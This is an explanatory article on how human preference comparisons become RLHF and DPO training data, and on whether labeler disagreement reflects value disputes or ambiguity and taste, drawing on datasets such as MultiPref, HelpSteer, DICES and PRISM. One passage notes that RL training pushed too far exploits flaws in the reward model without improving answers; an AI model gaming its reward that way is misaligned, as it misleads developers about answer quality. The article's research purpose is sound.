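# Telling value disagreement apart from ambiguity in contested preference comparisons

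## How comparisons between answers become training data

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to continue text. To teach it to answer people well, developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They collect thousands of these choices and train the model to produce the sort of answer people chose. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It dates in this form to 2017, and OpenAI's InstructGPT model made it popular in 2022. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveys 95 papers on learning from human feedback.

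People often disagree about which answer is better. They may have different values or tastes, or they may read the request differently. Some may have no preference and pick an answer only because the form requires one. The recorded votes can look the same in all these cases. Developers still have to decide how to handle these votes, and some methods for choosing which pairs to label deliberately select pairs whose outcome is uncertain.

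### Three pairs

Here, a pair is one prompt with two candidate answers. A labeler is whoever says which answer is better, usually a paid worker and sometimes another AI model. Three real pairs serve as examples throughout, all from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of why labelers disagree.

One prompt reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer describes itself in the first person as a robust, scalable server, while the other simulates the program by printing its command prompt and waiting for input. Both answers fit reasonable readings of the unclear prompt, and a labeler who wanted a simulation will choose differently from one who expected a description.

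Another user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. People disagree about which answer is better because some like more detail than others, not because anyone has misread anything.

The remaining prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer is that physical discipline is not acceptable, and the other starts listing ways. Labelers can read this question the same way and still disagree about how people may treat animals, or about whether an assistant should help. Of the three prompts, it is the best candidate for a value disagreement, meaning a split that remains when labelers share the same reading and facts. It may not be a pure case, because people also disagree about how physical discipline affects a pet. Zhang and colleagues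 print the pairs without vote counts, so the votes given for them below are invented.

### From votes to labels

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA built a public set of about 40,000 pairs of answers with more than 6,400 labelers. Three to five people judged each pair independently. Each chose one of six options, which rated either answer "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, and justified the choice in a sentence or two. Labelers could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie.

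The options are scored from −3 to +3, with no zero. For each pair, the developers kept the three votes that agreed most. If those three still differed by more than two points, they discarded the pair because they thought the task was probably too subjective or someone had missed something. Otherwise they averaged the three votes and rounded to a whole number. Pairs that rounded to zero stayed in the public release, but the developers did not train reward models on them.

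Under these rules, every pair that reaches the reward model carries three votes in the same direction, regardless of what the full group of labelers thought. Two "slightly better" votes for one answer and one for the other average to a third of a point, which rounds to zero, so the pair drops out of training. Any stronger opposition among the three votes exceeds the two-point limit, so that pair drops out too. If five labelers split three to two, all of them answering "better", the two dissenters count as outliers and the pair enters training as unanimous.

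Other datasets keep more of the disagreement. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four labelers. They can call a pair a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, a predecessor of NVIDIA's newer set, labelers score each answer separately from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two scores is used as the preference. Developers then usually take the majority vote, though other voting rules are possible.

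### From labels to scores

A reward model is a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number, a score for an answer to a given prompt. To learn scores from choices, developers need an assumption that links the two. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, from a statistics paper of 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. A gap of zero gives a probability of 50%. A gap of 0.4 gives 1 / (1 + 0.67), or about 60%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score has no meaning on its own.

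Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. If A's score is 0.4 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.51 when the label is A and 0.91 when it is B.

Suppose ten labelers judge one pair and six choose A. If each vote is its own training example, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of 6/4, about 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% predicted chance that a labeler prefers A. If the developer takes the majority vote first, the pair contributes one label for A and none for B. Only the other pairs and the limits of training then keep the gap from growing indefinitely.

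Real preferences may not fit the formula. A group of labelers can favor A over B, B over C and C over A, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the training objective in such cases picks the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones on average, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Because of the weighting, a developer who changes which pairs get labeled also changes where the model fits well and where it fits badly.

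### From scores to a finished system

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the rest of the process. Before any comparisons, the developer trains the language model to imitate good answers that people wrote. Once a reward model exists, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Pushed too far, this exploits flaws in the reward model without improving the answers, so the developer subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training then tries to maximize

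average score − β × (divergence from the starting model)

where β sets how heavily drift counts. The ideal solution has a simple form. It takes the probability that the starting model gave to each answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, runs this relation backwards. If scores fix the final probabilities, then probabilities also reveal the gap between scores:

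r(A) − r(B) = β × [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]

where π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the starting model. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model on the pairs directly, with no separate reward model. It is simpler to run, but as Liu and colleagues point out it keeps the assumption that one scale of scores lies behind everyone's choices.

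On either route, a narrow preference can have a large effect. In the ideal solution, a gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.4/β). With β at 0.1, that is a factor of about 55, so a system that started out equally likely to give either answer would give A around 98% of the time. Actual training only approximates this solution, so the real figure may differ, but a 60–40 preference among people does not generally produce a 60–40 mix of answers.

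### Three ways for a pair to be close

Papers on this subject call comparisons "close" based on at least three different measures. The vote margin is how far the labelers' votes on a pair are from an even split. The model margin is the gap between a reward model's scores for the two answers. Stated strength is how strongly one labeler says they prefer their chosen answer.

If four labelers split two against two on the pet question, each marking a significant preference, the vote margin is zero but stated strength is as high as the scale allows. If a reward model scores the refusal two points above the list of methods, the model margin is wide. On the necklace question, if all four labelers slightly prefer the short answer, the vote margin is as wide as possible while stated strength is at its lowest. A reward model that has learned from other pairs that long answers tend to win might give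 the two answers similar scores.

Zhang and colleagues found that labelers had significant preferences for opposite answers on 11% of the pairs in the preference dataset MultiPref and 15% of those in another, HelpSteer2. They also found that standard reward models scored the two answers about as far apart when labelers were divided as when they agreed.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) notes that a choice between two answers records only the direction of a preference, and that ordinary DPO uses nothing more. Researchers who also want the strength of the preference have tried to measure it from labelers' own statements and from how much labelers agree. In *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), adding agreement among the four MultiPref labelers to the training signal improved the reward model's score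 on a standard test by 3.0 percentage points, while adding stated strength improved it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

The link appears tighter in NVIDIA's newer dataset, partly because of how the data was cleaned. Khorasani and colleagues took answer pairs on which two labelers agreed and checked whether the remaining labeler sided with them. That happened 96% of the time when the two had mostly said "slightly better", and 100% of the time when they had expressed a stronger preference. The cleaning rules guarantee the 100%. If two labelers average more than 1.5 points, at least one of them voted 2 or 3, and any opposing vote is at least three points away from that. The developers had already removed every pair with a gap that large, so the result is weak evidence about how labelers behave before anyone filters their votes.

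The strength labelers state also seems to depend on who is asking and when. In the same dataset, labelers from the contractor Scale AI tended toward "better", while those from Translated, the contractor for the non-English pairs, produced many near-ties. Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractors may train people differently, or that the non-English prompts were easier and the answers more alike. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged some of their pairs again after three days. They chose the same side in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first said "much better", and in 17 of the 29 where they had said "slightly better". The samples are small, but "slightly better" seems to be an unreliable record of what someone prefers.

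### The worry, in four claims

Labels cost money, especially when the labeler has to be a doctor or a programmer, so developers want to buy only the useful ones. In active selection, an algorithm picks the unlabeled pairs predicted to improve the model most. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) starts from the intuition that pairs with nearly tied scores are the most ambiguous and therefore the most informative to label. Its method favors pairs for which the model's prediction of which answer should score higher is still uncertain. By contrast, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) favors pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, and matches or beats fixed datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels.

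If the selection method favors uncertain pairs, and people disagree about those pairs because their values differ, the training data may fill up with moral and political disputes. Whoever happens to be labeling would settle those disputes for everyone who later uses the system. This worry combines four claims, and each could be false while the others are true.

1. Close pairs are mostly value disputes, more like the pet question than like the database or the necklace.
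2. A reward model's uncertainty finds those disputes.
3. Active selection therefore sends labelers more value disputes than a random draw would.
4. On such pairs the choice of labeler decides what the system learns.

The argument uses "close" in two senses. The claim that close pairs are value disputes is about people, so it concerns the vote margin or stated strength of preference. Selection rules use the model's margin, or its uncertainty about that margin. If a reward model scores the refusal in the pet pair much higher, with little uncertainty, a rule that selects near-ties will skip that pair however strongly people disagree about it. The argument therefore requires the human and model quantities to be correlated, which has to be measured.

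Labelers influence the result even without active selection. If 60% of a population prefers A, and a developer draws three labelers at random and takes the majority vote, the minority's answer still wins about 35% of the time. Adding labelers would lower that figure only if they resemble the population. A large group recruited from one part of it will reliably return that part's view. The same applies to matters of taste, so if most close pairs turn out to resemble the necklace question, labelers would be deciding how long answers should be. That would affect users too, though few people would call it a moral problem.

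All four claims also rest on assumptions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies three in the standard process: that each person has a preference, that the labeling task captures it, and that combining the votes recovers a true signal when people disagree. Critics who worry about value disputes reject the third assumption but usually accept that the labelers had preferences to combine. A labeler who had never thought about disciplining pets, and who clicked on an answer to get to the next pair, has not taken a side in any dispute and might well choose the other answer if asked again next week.

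## The case that close comparisons are mostly value disputes

The researchers who come closest to defending the first claim, that close pairs are mostly value disputes, object that developers usually take a vote, keep the winning answer and treat anyone who chose the other one as mistaken. On a question like the one about disciplining a pet, the people who were outvoted may hold different values. Discarding their votes removes a moral position from the training data, and nobody can tell from the finished labels that anyone held it.

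Many researchers now share this complaint. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed work on data labeling from seven leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. They criticize the usual assumption of a single "ground truth" because it "treats human disagreement as technical noise rather than a vital sociotechnical signal". *PluriHarms* (2026), which collects human judgments about harm from AI, also attributes the disagreement to values, and speaks of "embracing disagreement as a feature of human value diversity rather than a flaw". The field took about ten years to move from the idea that disagreement is meaningful to the idea that it reflects values.

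### From noise to signal to an end in itself

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued against the belief that every example has one correct label. They had asked online workers to mark the relation, such as "treats" or "causes", between two highlighted terms in medical sentences. According to one sentence, people in World War II used DDT against the insects that carry typhus because antibiotics were scarce. A reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't literally express any relation between the two, and the workers disagreed. Aroyo and Welty concluded from cases like this that "disagreement is not noise but signal".

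The CrowdTruth method keeps every worker's answer. It counts the votes for each relation and gives the sentence a clarity score, which is the largest count divided by the square root of the sum of the squared counts. If everyone picks the same relation, the score is 1, and an even split between two relations gives about 0.71. Unclear sentences then count for less in training. The spread of answers became stable only at around 15 workers per sentence, so the three to five labelers per pair in some preference datasets may be too few.

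Aroyo and Welty also thought that detailed guidelines and expert annotators were overrated as remedies for disagreement. Guidelines did remove it, but by "perfuming the agreement scores", because people made choices they might not believe in. Medical experts agreed on only 30% of the sentences, and they tended to mark relations they knew to be true even where the sentence didn't express them.

Hardly any of Aroyo and Welty's examples involve values. The closest to a moral dispute is their remark that labelers would have called Osama bin Laden a hero in the 1990s and a terrorist after 2001. Their other examples are sentences that allow several readings, so the founding work of this tradition supports the view that close pairs are mostly ambiguous at least as well as the view that they are mostly value disputes.

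The research program takes its name from Plank's (2022) *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views can't all hold. Her term covers cases where people gave their best judgment and still differed, but not slips of attention. People may differ because the example is ambiguous, they are uncertain, they really disagree, or several answers are correct. Plank sorts existing methods into those that resolve variation, by voting or by deleting contested examples, and those that learn from it. She urges developers to publish each person's labels so that others can study the variation.

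Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) made the boldest version of this case three years later, in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. They describe how researchers first treated variation as noise, then as a signal that could improve a model's performance. They want a third stage, in which developers preserve variation as a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself, because it embodies human pluralism, whether or not it raises any score. Where a system has to give a single answer, they suggest following courts, which issue one binding ruling and record the dissenting opinions.

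Xu and colleagues write that preference labelers differ in how they weigh accuracy, conciseness, empathy and tone, and that these differences reflect "the diversity and pluralism of human values". Drawing on Zhang and colleagues, they note that labelers disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and that error alone explains fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

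Using this as evidence for the claim has two problems. First, if a liking for short answers counts as a value, the necklace question is a value dispute too, and so are most close pairs, almost by definition. The worry would then lose much of its force. Second, ruling out error still leaves ambiguity, which Xu and colleagues themselves include in human label variation. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists semantic ambiguity, subjective interpretation and value pluralism as separate sources of disagreement. The tradition makes a good case against throwing split votes away, but to show that values cause the splits, its defenders need evidence about who disagrees with whom, and why.

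### Do people with different backgrounds split differently?

If values are behind the splits, people who have led different lives should disagree in partly predictable ways. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), from researchers at Google, provides data to check this. The dataset contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In the more closely studied half of the project, 123 labelers in the United States, recruited to balance age, gender and ethnicity, each judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 labelers for careless work, leaving 104 judgments per conversation.

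*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 labelers, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among Black labelers, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White labelers. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racial violence explain the gap. This is plausible, but a labeler who didn't recognize the reference would also have called the exchange safe, because of missing knowledge rather than different values.

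The pattern is weaker over the whole collection. Homan and colleagues analyzed 252 labelers and 1,340 conversations, including a second set judged in India and the United States. Neither ethnicity nor gender alone had a clear effect once the analysis accounted for other characteristics, but combinations of the two did. East Asian women, for instance, were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe. Age also had a clear effect, although the paper reports its direction inconsistently.

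In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) measured the link between labelers' backgrounds and their judgments with a single index. It divides agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a value of 1 means that membership makes no difference. They found systematic disagreement along demographic lines in the 350 conversations. But in the lynching example, White labelers also disagreed among themselves, with 36% calling the exchange unsafe, so ethnicity accounts for only part of that split. This doesn't count heavily against the value view, since two people of the same age, gender and ethnicity can have opposite morals.

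The way DICES combines answers may also exaggerate disagreement. Each labeler answered 16 safety questions about a conversation, and a single "yes" marked the whole conversation as unsafe for that labeler. Two labelers could agree on 15 questions and still give the conversation opposite labels. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from labeler error and poor task design.

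### Asking 1,500 people

PRISM is closer to ordinary preference data, because participants compared answers from different models. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants first described their values and what they wanted from an AI system, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, which removes most of the difference in length that divides people on the necklace question.

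In the opening survey, most participants agreed that an AI system should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. The average score for reflecting their own values was 54, and answers spread widely in both directions. So participants already disagreed about whether value alignment matters before they saw any pairs to compare.

People choose their own topics in PRISM, so a difference in ratings might only mean that they asked about different things. To check, Kirk and colleagues looked for groups of people who had asked the same question, such as the seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed in such groups, which makes it hard to attribute all of the differences to the prompts.

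In the US sample, participants who saw the most popular model alongside three others picked it only 45% of the time, so no model was the first choice of a majority. This is weaker evidence of value disputes than it sounds, because picking at random among four answers would give each model 25%, and differences of taste could easily keep the favorite below half. Kirk and colleagues found that length, formatting, refusals and similar features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. The other 94% could reflect values, but also taste, differences in quality and ratings that the same person might not repeat.

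### Three psychiatrists

Ordinary people may have disagreed in DICES and PRISM because nobody trained them or told them clearly what to look for. That explanation applies much less to the labelers in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Four language models each answered 90 mental health prompts on matters such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and ADHD. Three certified psychiatrists rated all 360 answers on eight factors, including likely harm, correctness, empathy and whether the answer was clear about the limits of an AI system. Each factor had a five-point scale with a written description for every score. Before starting, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing where they differed.

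The psychiatrists still disagreed badly. The intraclass correlation, a standard measure, estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists' figures ran from 0.087 for the factor on AI limits, which Jafari and colleagues call "boundaries", to 0.295 for active listening. Pooled over all factors, the figure was 0.269, so about 73% of the variation came from the raters and measurement error. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, boundaries scored −0.203. Disagreement was largest for answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and smallest for ADHD.

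Afterwards Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and found three different ideas of good care:

- Expert A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. An answer that avoided harm generally passed, even if it did little else.
- Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. A safe answer could fail by being "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat".
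- Expert C looked for cultural context and gave high marks on boundaries only when an answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional.

The scores fit these ideas. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 on boundaries. Expert A required only that an answer suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy, and gave 170 answers a 4. Expert C gave 163 of those 170 a 2.

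Other explanations fit this poorly. If unclear questions cause the splits, written scales and practice with discussion should shrink them considerably. If the splits come from people who have no view and choose arbitrarily, they are unlikely to appear among certified psychiatrists with a worked-out account of good care. Taste also seems a poor description of a disagreement about what to tell a suicidal person. Expert B told Jafari and colleagues, "There's no blood test for a good response." The researchers doubt that more discussion would help, because agreement would require one of the psychiatrists to give up a defensible approach to care.

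The study is still less decisive than it looks, partly because the psychiatrists scored answers and did not choose between them. A strict rater and a lenient one can produce a negative alpha without ranking any two answers in opposite orders. If Expert A gives two answers 5 and 4 while Expert C gives them 3 and 2, their scores differ but both prefer the first answer. Some of the disagreement would probably remain in a comparison, though it is unknown how much, because the experts also related the factors differently. The correlation between empathy and boundaries scores was 0.90 for Expert B but 0.40 for Expert A, and a difference in strictness cannot produce that gap.

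It is also unclear whether the split on boundaries is a value disagreement, which by definition requires a shared reading and shared facts. "Clear about its limits" can mean an explicit reminder or an implicit one, and the experts seem to have read it differently despite the training. They may also have had different beliefs about how a reminder affects a person in distress, which is an unsettled factual question. The interviews took place after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have given tidier reasons than the ones they acted on. The three experts rated each answer only once, and there was no untrained group for comparison, so the study can't show how consistent each expert was or how much disagreement the training removed. Jafari and colleagues call their result an "existence proof", which seems right.

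A more general problem with the argument from training is that almost no result would count against the view it supports. When a split survives clear instructions, defenders of this view take it as a sign of principled disagreement. When instructions remove a split, Aroyo and Welty say that people have suppressed what they think, and Jafari and colleagues warn that longer training might produce conformity. Both suspicions are reasonable, but researchers could test the view more fairly by deciding in advance which splits clearer instructions should remove, then asking the labelers whether they had changed their minds or given in.

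### Sensitive topics and ordinary pairs

The main objection is that the researchers chose material likely to produce value disputes. The DICES conversations came from people trying to make a chatbot misbehave. Kirk and colleagues asked each PRISM participant for six conversations, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial. They write that they chose such issues because there "we expect interpersonal and cross-cultural disagreement". The psychiatrists judged answers to people at risk. Studies like these can show fairly convincingly that value disputes exist, but not that they make up most of the close comparisons in an ordinary pool, where many users want help with code, recipes or gifts. When PRISM's participants could talk about anything, they leaned toward popular culture, cooking and travel.

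Value disputes can be very common among moral questions and still rare among contested pairs. Suppose that 3% of prompts raise a moral question and that labelers split over values on half of those, while they split on 30% of the other prompts for other reasons. A pool of 1,000 pairs then contains 306 contested pairs, of which 15, or about 5%, are value disputes. The 3% is invented, and the real share of moral questions would differ between a companionship app and a programming assistant.

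Defenders can reply that counting pairs is the wrong way to measure the problem, because a wrong guess about the necklace wastes a few seconds of a user's time, while an answer about suicide can lead to a death. Jafari and colleagues point out that different approaches put different people at risk. A cautious system that cuts conversations short may harm users who have no access to a professional, while a permissive one may fail someone in an acute crisis. Jafari and colleagues also cite work in which about 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialized task. If three experts with incompatible ideas of good care label those examples, their disagreement could affect everything the system does.

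This reply works best for specialized systems and for safety training, where developers seek out provocative prompts and DICES may be fairly typical of the data. It is weaker for a general assistant, because 1,000 examples have less influence when scattered among 40,000 pairs than when they make up the whole training set. It also replaces the original claim with a different one, that a minority of close pairs deserves most of the attention. That may well be true, but a developer would still have to find those pairs among a much larger number that people dispute for other reasons.

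## The case that close comparisons are mostly ambiguity and taste

Zhang and colleagues looked for those other reasons by reading contested pairs from two ordinary preference datasets. They concluded that most disagreements come from unclear prompts and differences over style, such as how long an answer should be. If they are right, the first claim in the worry is false for everyday data. The typical contested pair would resemble the database or necklace example, and a dispute like the one about disciplining a pet would be fairly unusual.

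### How often labelers disagree

The datasets are MultiPref, which has four labelers per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five labelers each. Most prompts come from real conversations between users and chatbots. HelpSteer2's developers had dropped the pairs with the most disagreement from their public release, so Zhang and colleagues went back to the individual votes and restored those pairs.

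Preferences on a pair are "diverging" if labelers disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them stated more than a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, a one-point difference between the two answers' scores counts as a slight preference, and a larger difference as a significant one. Preferences diverge on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Agreement was low overall, with a weighted Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance level) of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

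Diverging pairs are not quite the same as close ones. A three-to-one vote can count as diverging despite its wide margin, while a two-to-two vote in which everyone has only a slight preference does not, even though it is about as close as a pair can get. The study therefore covers pairs on which somebody felt fairly strongly and leaves out many of those nearest to a tie.

### Ten causes

Zhang and colleagues worked out a list of ten causes from 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs in each dataset.

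| Cause | What labelers seem to disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
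| Safety | Whether to decline because of possible harm | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to decline because the task seems impossible | 4% | 4% |
| Comply versus refuse | Whether to help at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse versus refuse | How to decline | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether an answer is wrong, and how much that matters | 14% | 24% |

Many of the examples are hard to see as moral disputes. One user asked how two Chinese styles of hot pot differ, and one model answered with a numbered list while the other used headings. Another user asked for a refried bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", and labelers had to choose between two nonsense poems.

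The shares add up to 161% for MultiPref and 162% for HelpSteer2 because a pair can have more than one cause. A pair with a long answer with headings and a short plain paragraph would count under both verbosity and format. Refusals probably count twice by design, once for the reason the model declined and once for what the other answer did. In HelpSteer2, capabilities and comply versus refuse are both at 4%, and these may well be the same pairs.

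This overlap makes the main conclusion less precise than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues write that factors such as verbosity, complexity and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. But when labelers disagree over two refusals of different lengths, the disagreement can count toward verbosity even if they cared only about what the refusals said. Based on the table alone, the share of diverging MultiPref pairs with at least one of the four style causes could be anywhere from 38% to 82%.

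The two datasets also differ on refusals, which appear in about 25% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 4% in HelpSteer2. These figures add the comply-versus-refuse and refuse-versus-refuse pairs, which don't overlap. The datasets probably differ because MultiPref includes prompts from a collection that Anthropic made for training models to be harmless. Adding more such prompts would presumably raise the share of possible value disputes, even if the same people did the labeling.

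Strong opposition was more typical of contested pairs in HelpSteer2, which has hardly any refusals, than in MultiPref. Pairs with significant preferences on both sides made up 15% of HelpSteer2, well over half of the 24% that diverged. In MultiPref they made up 11%, out of the 39% that diverged. People apparently can feel strongly about length, layout or a mistake, so a developer who treated strong feelings as a sign of a value dispute would often be wrong.

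In a newer dataset, from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Agreement, measured with another version of kappa, was highest for law and regulation (0.50) and science and technology (0.48), and lowest for daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35). Differences in taste would produce this order. Value disputes might too, but one would have to explain why they are worse in the arts than in law.

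### What reading the pairs leaves open

Zhang and colleagues assigned the causes themselves, without asking the labelers. To check the scheme, three of them independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and 0.68 and 0.62 on a measure that gives credit for partial matches. That is decent agreement for a task like this, but it only shows that three researchers saw similar things in a pair. They would all notice the difference between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one, for example, even if length didn't decide any labeler's vote.

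The study also does not compare the disputed pairs with pairs on which labelers agreed. Chatbot answers often differ in length and layout. If 40% of the undisputed pairs differed just as visibly in length, finding such a difference in 40% of the disputed pairs would explain very little.

Sampling error matters most for the rarer causes. A count of 5 in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true share from 2% to 11%. The labelers were also a fairly narrow group. MultiPref used 189 English speakers from the recruitment site Prolific, and HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 people in the United States. A more varied group might disagree more often over values without disagreeing more often over headings.

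Some of the splits filed under style or refusals could also express values. One MultiPref user asked why Latinos are privileged. One answer said that Latinos, like all people, can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other apologized and said that they are not privileged. Zhang and colleagues count this as refuse versus refuse, but a labeler might prefer one answer for its tone or because of a political view about who is privileged. Expert B, the psychiatrist who failed safe answers for being cold, had moral reasons for an objection that looks stylistic. The most heated disputes may also differ from typical ones. When Zhang and colleagues had a model pick the 50 most divisive prompts in another benchmark, 42% involved a choice between complying and refusing.

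Disagreements that look like differences in style can also come from ambiguity. The ten causes include unclear prompts but not unclear instructions to the labeler. A person asked which answer is "better" may pick the one they would like to receive, or the one they think most users would like. Two people who share a taste for short answers could then vote differently on the necklace. More explicit criteria help only up to a point. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), two people applied written criteria to AI-generated images of objects that blind people use. Their agreement was 0.88 for a braille notetaker but 0.64 for a guide cane, because they read some criteria differently. Rewording might have fixed some of these differences, but others came from context that only the designers of the criteria had.

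Researchers can ask labelers for their reasons. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded whether each labeler preferred an answer for being more helpful, more accurate, more concise or less harmful, or for some other reason. If labelers disagree because they have different priorities, those who give the same reason should agree more often. The link between reasons and agreement just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055), so this is only weak evidence for the idea.

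### Adding the missing context

A stronger test is to change what labelers know. If they disagree because each has imagined a different user, describing the user should reduce their disagreement.

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, set out the theory behind this. They note that two labelers typically agree on only about 65% of comparisons, where coin flips would give 50%. They borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances. Most judgments about chatbot answers are non-basic, since the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking. In their model a labeler guesses the user's situation from the prompt and then judges the answers for that situation, so that across many labelers

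P(A preferred) = Σ P(context | prompt) × P(A preferred | prompt, context)

where the sum runs over the possible contexts. Suppose a user asks about Schrödinger's cat, and 95% of labelers would choose the simple answer for a beginner and 95% the technical one for a physics student. If 60% of them imagine a beginner, the simple answer gets 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 59% of the vote. The pair looks contested even though labelers agree almost completely about what each reader needs.

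To study such cases, Pitis and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which the right choice reverses with the context. In one, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers nutrition and history, and the other covers economics. The first should win if the criterion is "Incorporates verified nutritional facts and historical data", and the second if the criterion is about the food industry. Human judges shown 100 samples matched the intended choice 97% of the time when the context was a criterion and 95% when it was a short story about the user.

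These figures show that people can apply a context once they have one, a weaker result than it may seem. The criterion about nutrition nearly specifies the preferred response, and Pitis and colleagues deliberately made the choices easy. They also point out the extreme case, in which the context states which response is preferred. A context that specific would end any disagreement, including a moral one. On the pet question, telling labelers that the user is writing a history of dog training would be a fair test for ambiguity. An instruction never to help anyone hurt an animal would also produce agreement, but only because someone had already settled the dispute for the labelers.

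Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) ran a more realistic test in *Contextualized Evaluations*. They first had a language model sort 3,580 prompts from five chatbot test collections by type, allowing more than one type per prompt. It classed 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as lacking essential information. It classed only 2% as ambiguous in the narrow sense of having several meanings, like "What is a transformer?" If these labels are roughly right, labelers usually understand the words of a prompt but lack information about the person who wrote it.

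Language models then generated up to ten follow-up questions, with answers, for each prompt. For "Is coffee good for you?", one of these answers might be that the user has hypertension. Three people judged each pair of responses, either with or without this context. The experiment covered 100 prompts and three pairs of models that were adjacent in a public ranking.

- Without context, agreement was between 66% and 71%.
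- When only the judges saw the context, agreement rose by 3 to 5 points. None of the three increases was statistically significant.
- When the models saw the context before answering as well, agreement rose by 3 to 9 points over the starting level, and one of the increases was significant.

The second result is the cleaner test of the claim about ambiguity, because the answers stayed the same, but it is also the weaker result. In the third, the models wrote new answers, so the context may have helped by making one answer visibly better. Much of the context concerned length, format and level of detail, so the judges were learning about the user's tastes as well as the user's situation, and they still disagreed a good deal.

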